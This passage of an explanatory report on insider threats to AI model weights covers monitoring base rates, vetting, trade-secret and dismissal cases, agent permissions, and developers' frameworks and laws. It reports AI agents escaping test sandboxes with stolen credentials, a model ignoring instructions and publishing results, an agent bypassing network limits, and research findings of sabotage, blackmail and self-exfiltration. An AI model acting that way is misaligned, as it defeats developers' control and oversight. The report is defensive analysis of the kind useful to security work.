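where b is the share of person-days on which a theft is under way, d is the chance that the software flags such a day, and f is the false-alarm rate. Here b is one in 100,000 and f is one in 1,000. Even perfect detection can't make up for a false-alarm rate a hundred times higher than the rate of theft. Doubling d from 50 to 100 percent only raises the chance that an alert is real from 0.5 to 1 percent.

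Monitoring fewer people or reducing false alarms is much more effective. The table assumes the software flags all five of the thief's days.

| People with access | False-alarm rate | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 25 | 17% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 91% |

Need-to-know reduces the number of people with access. A narrow interface should reduce the false-alarm rate, because ordinary work looks much more uniform when people can do only five things than when they can run any command on a server. The tenfold reduction in the last two rows is a guess.

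The table assumes a thief every year, which overstates the share of alerts that are real. With one thief in ten years, a developer with 20 authorized people and a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate gets 50 false alerts for every five true ones, so about 9 percent of alerts are real. With 2,000 authorized people, 0.1 percent of alerts are real.

Five hundred alerts a year is two per working day, which one investigator could probably handle. After clearing three hundred innocent people in a row, however, the investigator may clear the next person too quickly, which is a bigger concern than the salary. The alerts also affect many staff. If they fall at random, each employee has a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰) of triggering at least one in a year.

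Monitoring also has to work before a copy is finished, so either the software has to automatically suspend an account that attempts something dangerous, or other controls, such as an egress limit, have to slow the theft. If the software has a 5 percent chance of detecting a theft on any given day, it catches a twelve-day theft 46 percent of the time and a 185-day theft almost always. This assumes that each day's chance is independent, which is optimistic because a method that evades detection one day will probably evade it the next.

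### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaching his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer access law, and committing fraud. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025), xAI alleges that Li joined the company in 2024, helped train its chatbot, Grok, accepted a job at OpenAI and sold $7 million of xAI shares, then took trade secrets in July 2025.

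According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li resigned three days after selling the shares. xAI says he later admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and admitted trying to cover his tracks. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the accusation covers xAI's "entire code base".

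The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Judge Rita Lin modified and signed on September 2, gave Li three business days to hand over his devices, online accounts and passwords for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. Li's lawyer objected that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself, and Lin asked both sides for written arguments on that. She found the evidence sufficient for a temporary order, which requires much less proof than a verdict.

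xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 and again on June 15, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a candidate about past projects is a routine part of hiring. The ruling doesn't decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

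If xAI's account is right, Li is a clear example of the insider this section describes, an early engineer who worked on the model and also used his access for something other than his job. The warning signs were weak, because a company can't see an employee accept a job elsewhere, and plenty of honest staff sell shares or resign. A developer could reasonably lower the download limits of anyone who sells most of their shares, as long as it applies the rule to everyone and the limits still allow normal work.

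A court can use a restraining order to make someone surrender the devices he names, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, a commentary that relies on unnamed reports, adds that Li allegedly deleted logs. If he did, xAI kept at least some of its logs where he could alter them.

### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

Vetting is meant to keep people who would misuse their access away from the weights. The SL5 draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Candidates at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that the US government uses for security clearances. The developer then checks their answers against sources that a private company may lawfully use.

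| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the person and their referees | Acknowledging two-person authorization, notice of travel |
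| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Each level adds obligations to those of the level before it. Some are useful even if they deter nobody, because they make ambiguous conduct a clear breach. SenL-3 limits second jobs, for example, so Linwei Ding's secret start-up would have been grounds for removing his access even without proof of theft.

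The draft requires repeat background checks less often at lower levels, with the longest interval, 18 months, at SenL-1. It also requires a check when someone moves to a higher level or when monitoring finds something worrying. People who start work before their vetting is complete need extra controls in the meantime. The draft leaves these controls to a separate document.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they don't know whether it is strong enough for SL5. A company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts. Developers might get government help with such checks through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation.

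Private vetting probably isn't enough against the adversary the draft describes, and government vetting may not be either. The NSA employee who lent Snowden his certificate held a government clearance. Vetting also has a base-rate problem. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would steal weights, and a check catches half of such people while wrongly rejecting 2 percent of the rest. For every 1,000 candidates, the developer would turn away about 20 honest ones and still have an even chance of hiring the thief. Halving the risk is useful, but someone who passed the check can be bribed years later. The strictest vetting therefore makes most sense for the few custodians whose access no interface can make harmless.

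### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute concerns confidential information about model designs, not weights, but it gives some idea of how enforcement affects the people subject to it.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI fired all three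 in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI told the Journal that the three researchers had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It said using Signal without approval was not the only reason for their dismissal, and it denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described, and that OpenAI was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The leaders didn't specify the breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

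The researchers say that they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation for their dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Korbak was a contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident with its agents. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak it dismissed him for communicating with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR.

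Wang's case bears most directly on need-to-know. She says that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked the company to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal, but it never did. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately. According to Wang, OpenAI cited repeated access to the mailbox, but the company told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. If her account is right, an expiry date on her access would have protected both her and the executive.

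In an open letter, the three fired researchers said that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts more briefly. The evidence for and against a chilling effect comes from the two parties to the dispute, researchers with a grievance and the company they accuse, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

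The risk exists whichever side is right, because a developer relies on staff to report a colleague's odd request, admit their own mistakes and refuse a manager who wants an improper approval. People who think an honest report could end their career will do these things less often, and monitoring software can't do them instead.

Clearer rules about what employees may share with evaluators would help. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and according to the Journal it told employees to share information with them except for certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees can follow a rule like that without guessing. An approved channel for talking to evaluators, with a log both sides can see, would also remove the need to search anyone's phone.

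### The confused deputy

AI agents can misuse properly granted access without any dishonesty. The programmer Norm Hardy described the basic problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to certain system files, including the company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it acts for one party with permissions it received for another purpose.

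Suppose an AI developer has a repair agent that can read any checkpoint and write to any team's storage. Ben, who isn't allowed to read checkpoints, tells the agent he is investigating a fault and asks it to copy one to his team's folder. The storage system allows the copy because the agent has permission to make it. Ben now has the checkpoint without having stolen a credential, and the agent was only trying to help. The request might not come from a person at all, since an agent can mistake text in a document it is reading for an instruction.

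Training the agent to refuse improper requests would help, but the protection would then depend on the agent's judgement. Technical enforcement means giving the agent only the permissions it should have for the person it is serving at that moment:

allowed = A ∩ U ∩ T

Here A is what the agent may do, U is what its user may do, and T is what the task requires. Suppose the agent may read logs and measure or copy any checkpoint, while Ana may read logs and measure checkpoint 7. If her task is to measure checkpoint 7, the agent can do only that. If Ben asks for a copy, A, U and T have no action in common, so the storage system refuses.

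In practice this could work as follows.

1. The agent has its own identity and never uses Ana's password or session. Ana starts the task and confirms it with her security key.
2. An authorization service works out the overlap and issues a token that names the agent, Ana, the ticket, the permitted operations and an expiry time, perhaps fifteen minutes later. The token works only on the machine where the agent is running.
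3. The storage system checks the token at every request. For a longer task, the service recalculates the overlap each time it renews the token, so the agent loses access soon after Ana does.
4. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, it can pass on some of its permissions but can't add any.
5. The log records both the agent and Ana.

The formula works for training if the operation is "start this training run", which the engineer and her agent are both allowed to do. The training program then reads the weights under its own grant, even though the engineer who started it is not allowed to read them.

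Need-to-know is harder to enforce when one agent serves several people. If an agent measures a checkpoint for Ana and then answers a question from Ben, it may reveal information from her task. The safest arrangement is a fresh copy of the agent for each task, with no shared memory. Scheduled maintenance has no user, so the agent doing it needs its own narrow grant of access and a named employee who is responsible for it.

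Limits on how much data a user can take out must also count the output of that user's agents. If Ana is allowed 20 megabytes a day and each of her thousand agents gets the same allowance, the agents can together take out 20 gigabytes a day, or two terabytes in 100 days.

Ana can still misuse the access she is entitled to, and an agent with aims of its own could misuse the same permissions. The overlap only limits how much either can do.

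### OpenAI's agents in July and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving models that weren't available to the public. In one, agents taking a hacking test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where the test's answers were stored. ABC News reports that they used stolen credentials. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and published them. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed this incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

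In another incident on September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

In all three incidents, the isolation failed to contain the system it was meant to confine. A filter on an internet connection has to detect every improper use, and a capable agent can try many. The SL5 draft's network has no outside connection. Experiments that AI models write and run take place on that network, on confined machines with few privileges, outside the weight enclaves. An egress limit sized for weights would have made little difference in these incidents, because test answers and chatbot questions take up only kilobytes.

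The stolen credentials illustrate the danger of standing privileges, which is access that stays valid even when nobody is using it. Short-lived, device-bound tokens would be much less useful to an agent that found them.

OpenAI withdrew the model that had published its results, recorded its misbehaviour and, according to one of the company's safety researchers, redeployed it internally with better safeguards. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It also paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, and AP reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. These measures slow down a company that is racing its competitors, so they suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but they don't show that the new isolation works.

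OpenAI's staff investigated the Hugging Face attack partly by reading the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that these models write before acting. They do not have this advantage with human suspects. Balesni and Korbak had campaigned against designs that reason with fewer written steps, because the notes are useful only while models keep writing them.

### Whether a misaligned model is an insider

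*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that the US government should treat models with access to sensitive systems as insiders. A model is misaligned if it acts on goals that its developers or users didn't intend. Apollo Research divides insider risk into two elements, authorized access and harmful actions. Neither requires malice, since the usual government definition includes people who do harm unwittingly.

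AI models are increasingly granted access that they could misuse. Apollo Research reports that the US military runs models on classified networks, and that its platform GenAI.mil has reached more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have shown early forms of harmful behaviour, including sabotage, blackmail, covertly gaining extra permissions and trying to copy their own weights. Apollo Research accepts that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real use, but thinks these findings justify preparation.

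Existing insider-threat programmes may miss misuse by AI agents because most of their rules define an insider as a person. A memo from Apollo Research recommends that the government test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and restrict what they can do if testing and monitoring fail. It also recommends deciding in advance which behaviour should lead to a model losing access. The memo concerns government agencies, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an AI developer, whose agents may work on the systems that store their own weights.

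Need-to-know applies to an AI agent just as it does to an engineer, but vetting and deterrence work differently for the two, so Apollo Research goes too far in calling these kinds of insider "functionally indistinguishable". A model has no career to lose, and no court can order it to hand over its devices. It also has no past employers to interview. A developer can test it thousands of times in situations that no employer could stage for a person, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would in actual use.

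Some controls are easier to apply to agents than to staff. A developer can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy, and can suspend it on weak evidence without damaging a career. False alerts about agents therefore do less harm, but there will be more of them. If agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags 0.1 percent, it produces 100 false alerts daily.

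The comparison between staff and AI agents fails most seriously for two-person authorization. If two custodians each have an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01 percent. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so whatever is wrong with one is probably wrong with the other, and the chance that both are corrupt stays close to 1 percent. The copies also don't need to find and recruit each other. The Journal describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together against Hugging Face. A developer should therefore never count one copy of a model as the second approver for another copy's request, and both approvers should be human for operations that copy or decrypt weights.

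## What AI developers have committed to and what the law requires

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's access controls, so most of what they know comes from safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. Some frameworks list specific controls on weights, while others state only which kinds of thieves the company expects to stop.

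### Anthropic's promise about insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties protections to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the company's own scale, which is separate from RAND's. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. It announced more than a hundred security controls. These include two-party authorization for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, both of which work even if the user is dishonest.

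In the same month, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the range of thieves the standard has to stop. The earlier wording had excluded insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. The standard has to stop theft by all other employees, whom the policy calls "basic" insiders.

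The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill or backing. An engineer with no accomplices or special talent counts as sophisticated if she can request temporary access to a relevant server. RAND's SL3 covers such insiders, so ASL-3 offers less protection than SL3 on this point.

Anthropic does restrict these people. Two-party authorization applies mainly to them, since nobody else can ask for the weights. The exclusion means only that Anthropic doesn't promise its controls are enough to stop them.

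Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, relies on regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal was for Anthropic to become as good at finding ways around its models' safeguards as all its bug bounty participants combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. The target dates let outsiders see whether Anthropic meets its goals, but Anthropic can change the goals.

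Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists model weight security among "blocking interventions" in an appendix on monitoring internal use, alongside sandboxing (running programs in isolation) and reviews of code changes. That placement suggests that weight controls now have to stop the company's own models as well as its staff. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during tests.

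METR's staff come closest to being an outside check. Their access at Anthropic extends to hardware, offices and internal tools, according to the Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's dismissals, which Mint also carried. They are there to assess safety and might never test whether an engineer can copy a checkpoint. This access also makes them insiders, so their permissions need to be as narrow as anyone else's.

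### The argument for leaving some insiders out

The reasoning behind the exclusion of sophisticated insiders goes roughly like this:

1. Full protection against people who already have access to the right systems is very expensive.
2. Current models would do limited harm if someone stole them.
3. Other thieves are likelier to try.
4. So a developer should stop the likelier thieves now and leave sophisticated insiders for later.

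An Anthropic employee made a version of this argument in an online discussion of the policy. At that capability level, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought security that could stop most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat. He thought theft by a rival company would add little to the danger.

The claim about expense is true of full protection. Stopping an engineer backed by a foreign state may take new buildings, new chips and vetting that no private company can carry out. But much of the protection against an engineer acting alone is cheap by comparison, because access grants that expire, a second approver and a key that never leaves its hardware don't require a new data centre. Expense is therefore a better reason for the policy to exclude state-backed insiders, as its earlier version did, than to exclude everyone with access.

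Anthropic has since weakened the claim about harm. myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* summarizes a threat report the company published in September 2026. According to the summary, Anthropic considered older models such as Claude Opus 4 far below the level needed to help with dangerous biological research, but said it could no longer give the same assurance about current ones. It responded with stricter safeguards on biology questions, which don't restrict someone who has stolen the weights.

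So the claim was reasonable for the model that prompted the ASL-3 protections but is doubtful for its successors. The best models are also often unreleased, so a thief inside the company could take one that no customer has. SC Media reports that by August Anthropic had two models more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and that its researchers were using the better of them heavily.

It is harder to judge who is most likely to steal weights. Criminals and hobbyists certainly attack more often than employees do, but Linwei Ding took Google's secrets through his own account, and xAI alleges that Xuechen Li took its secrets in much the same way. Neither case involves weights, and two cases prove little, but they are a reason to doubt that insiders with access are unlikely to steal weights. The likelihood also depends on how capable the models are, because an intelligence service has more reason to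 recruit someone with access to a more valuable model.

Even if the premise about likelihood is right, the conclusion depends on how much harm a theft would do. Suppose measures against criminals cost $20 million a year and lower the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 1 percent, while measures against sophisticated insiders cost $50 million a year and lower it from 1 to 0.5 percent. If a theft would do $1 billion of harm, the measures against criminals are worth buying because they prevent $40 million of expected harm a year, but those against insiders prevent only $5 million. If a theft would do $20 billion of harm, the two sets prevent $800 million and $100 million a year, so the developer should buy both. These numbers are invented, but in general, as models become more dangerous, protection against insiders becomes worth buying, even though criminals may remain the better first target.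 A developer that keeps the exclusion therefore has to keep showing that a theft would do little harm.

### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models on machines that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The online discussion began when a critic asked how the policy treats people who work at those companies.

The critic argued that data-centre managers and executives at these companies have access to "systems that process model weights" because they can get to the machines. If that makes them sophisticated insiders, the exclusion covers perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers of the policy would guess 50 to 100. If it doesn't, Anthropic has to protect the weights from them, and the critic thought it probably didn't, which would mean it was breaking its own policy. He thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could read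 the weights while a server was using them, especially if an executive kept supervisors away.

The critic thought it could be a sensible trade-off for Anthropic not to defend against rivals the size of Google, provided that its policy said so plainly.

The Anthropic employee read "sophisticated insider" narrowly, as someone with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had that access. He couldn't explain why the policy used the broader wording. As he understood it, the standard requires protection against cloud staff who have access to the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights, and Anthropic was well protected against them. He said the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had checked its partners' controls. He also said Anthropic would still treat theft by someone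 outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

Another participant defended the cloud companies, arguing that physical access to a server doesn't give anybody a way to log in to it, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed Amazon's Nitro System and found no gaps in its protection of customers' data from staff. The critic replied that attackers with unrestricted access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs on confidential inference describes protections that data centres would need and don't yet have.

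The critic is right about the wording, because access to a system that processes weights is broader than authorized access to weights. A technician who replaces accelerators has only the former. On the technical question, each side is right about a different attack. Nitro protects well against an administrator at a keyboard, but commercial designs do not cover physical attacks, which TEE.fail showed to be practical. The figure of thousands still overstates the danger, because an executive who wanted the weights would need technicians to open the racks and engineers to run the attack, and any of them might report it.

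Anthropic could settle the question by defining insiders according to what they can do. A policy might cover everyone who can copy weights, run code on them, or physically access the hardware. For each of these three groups, it might state whether the company claims to stop a lone thief, a criminal group or a state. Readers could then check why cloud staff fall under the standard or outside it.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

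OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, explicitly requires access to models with "High" capability to be limited by job function, need-to-know and least privilege. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. Staff must log in with multi-factor authentication from managed devices, and the company must record and review their access. The framework uses stronger language for changes to critical infrastructure, which "should undergo multi-person approval", than for access to the models themselves, which "may require additional approvals".

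It is also unclear how binding these passages are. OpenAI introduces the list with the words "We will require", but places it in an appendix of illustrative examples that readers shouldn't take as definitive.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. It was published in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework lists these protections for unreleased weights:

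- encryption in storage and in transit
- continuous monitoring, with access controls such as multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging
- software interfaces that only authorized staff can use, with a limit on the rate of access
- screening and training for employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity
- isolated environments for running models, with restricted outgoing connections by default

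The last item appears under "Insider threats", so in practice OpenAI treats its models as possible insiders. The framework gives less attention to the staff of hosting companies. It mentions access controls and inspections at hosting sites but doesn't include those companies' employees among the people OpenAI screens.

Several mechanisms on this list could enforce need-to-know, but the wording leaves OpenAI a good deal of freedom. The framework mentions multi-party approval only as an example of an access control, and doesn't specify which operations need it, how many people must approve or whether an administrator can turn it off. A company could require two approvals to delete a checkpoint but only one to copy it, and still truthfully publish the same sentence. In ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI also lists egress controls and an insider-risk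 programme among its defences, again without limits or numbers.

Outside auditors check some of AI developers' security practices. OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. A SOC 2 audit can catch a company that skips its own approvals, but it isn't designed to establish whether those approvals would stop a determined engineer, because the company largely chooses which controls the auditor tests.

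OpenAI also ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research assessed its safety systems, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the security firm Cathedral would help test its defences. Days earlier, according to NDTV, Cathedral had said that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

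*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, calls for more specific evidence, including the results of attempted break-ins and a list of the attackers that OpenAI does and doesn't expect to withstand. It also calls for a principle that even staff should find it very hard to download weights. OpenAI could cheaply show that it meets this principle by giving an outside tester an ordinary researcher's account and a week to try to copy a decoy checkpoint.

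### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends protection at about SL2 for models that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Because RAND's SL2 threat model excludes insiders, the framework doesn't recommend protecting a model with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities against insiders, such as a disgruntled engineer, unless the model is also very useful for AI research.

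Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, limits access to high-risk models to a core research team and access to critical-risk models to a small number of experts. Meta also promises to protect critical-risk models from theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The access limits are close to need-to-know, but Meta doesn't commit to any mechanism for enforcing them, and the commercial condition lets it decide that a mechanism costs too much.

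xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, claims security good enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. An employee acting alone is presumably a non-state actor. If xAI's allegations against Li are true, its controls had failed against exactly such a person shortly before the company published its claim, though the case is about code and other secrets, not weights.

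*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

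The scores cover all of risk management, so they don't rank the companies on weight security. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it, so a developer with strict controls but a short document would score badly. But their remarks on wording do apply to weight security. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has broken a commitment.

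The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not states. That may be right, but readers can't confirm it from the published frameworks, which don't give the numbers that RAND's SL3 depends on, such as how many people can copy weights.

### What the law asks for

| Law or code | What it asks for on weights | Does it name a mechanism? |
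|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A security goal that covers insiders, and a list of measures to reach it | Yes, but developers may use equivalent alternatives |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that describes how the developer secures unreleased weights | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar published framework, from January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A risk framework and a yearly outside audit of security safeguards | It requires an outside check |

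The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out what that means. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a recognized way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act.

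The code requires signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. It doesn't define how capable those insiders must be, but Anthropic probably couldn't comply by excluding everyone with access. An appendix sets out measures for protecting unreleased weights. The developer keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypts the files, and decrypts them only into temporary memory for legitimate use. It also uses confidential computing "as appropriate" and admits only required staff to the sites. Software that can reach the weights should have limits, such as a cap on its output, and few people should have access without such limits.

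Another measure is close to an enforced need-to-know rule. Only the people and programs that require access to the weights may have it, and the developer must enforce this with multi-factor authentication and audit who has access at least every six months. To address insider threats, the code adds background checks on anyone who has or could reasonably get access to the weights, training in recognizing such threats, and sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

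OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the code's headings closely but is less exact. It limits access to "authorized personnel" and promises "regular review", while the code limits access to required personnel and calls for a review at least every six months. OpenAI may still meet the code's requirements, because the published framework only summarizes the one it prepares under the code, and the EU's AI Office can ask for more than is published.

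SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. The law explicitly covers actions by people both inside and outside the company. Weights presumably count as unreleased when customers can use the model but can't download it.

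This turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording makes this worse. If a developer promises two approvals for every copy of the weights, it breaks the law when an engineer makes a copy with one, but the same copy would not be a violation if the developer had promised only "appropriate access controls". The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete the details that would make the framework useful. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4. Under the AI Act, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to 3 percent of it, or $600 million.

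Publication has some effect by itself. OpenAI has promised to publish important changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days, so journalists and regulators would know if it dropped multi-party approval from the list.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The bill the legislature had passed called for reasonable protections against unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors", but did not specify how developers should provide them.

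Illinois requires more checking. According to CPO Magazine, its law requires a third party to audit security safeguards every year and developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours. Auditors can find missing approvals by comparing the developer's policy with its records. The audit will be more useful if they also try to add a custodian or copy a decoy without approval, to see whether the approvals can be bypassed.

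Lawmakers have a reason to avoid naming specific mechanisms, which can become outdated. A statute from 2010 might have required staff to change their passwords every month, and developers would still have to follow that outdated rule. The EU code addresses this by stating an objective alongside each measure and accepting any alternative that achieves it. This seems the best approach so far, because it gives developers something definite to do while leaving room for better technology.

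### What security costs research

NDTV reports that Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some OpenAI staff had complained to the company's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT launched, and came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

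DePue has a point about the burden on research, but there are no good measurements of how much research a developer loses by enforcing need-to-know. The available evidence is indirect. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. That month OpenAI reported that some research workloads had resumed under its new controls, while others needed further changes first. The tests on Nvidia's B200 chips found that encryption during training can slow a server by 10 to 13 percent.

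How much access controls slow a developer down depends on who has to wait. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, and its controls take up a tenth of the time of the 100 who work closely with weights. The loss equals the work of ten people, or 0.5 percent of the total. But if the controls delay the main training run by a day every month, and most of the company is waiting for that run, everyone slows down by about 3 percent. A developer can keep the loss near the lower figure by giving the training program its own access grant, so that it can restart after a crash without waiting for approval.

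Developers who care about speed also have a reason to protect weights. If controls slow development by 3 percent, they delay it by about 11 days a year. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead over the thief, the controls are worth that delay once they lower the yearly chance of theft by about 6 percentage points.

This calculation holds only if the thief is the rival that the company fears. OpenAI competes mainly with Google and Anthropic. If a foreign state stole OpenAI's best model, OpenAI's position against those two would hardly change, while other people would bear much of the harm. DePue claims that leaders put speed ahead of security "even from our greatest national adversaries," as one would expect of companies in that position. This incentive is also the best argument for a legal duty, because a rule that slows every developer equally leaves their relative positions unchanged.

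Without such a rule, developers may weaken their safeguards in response to one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first establish that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. But Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if several companies measure themselves against competitors.

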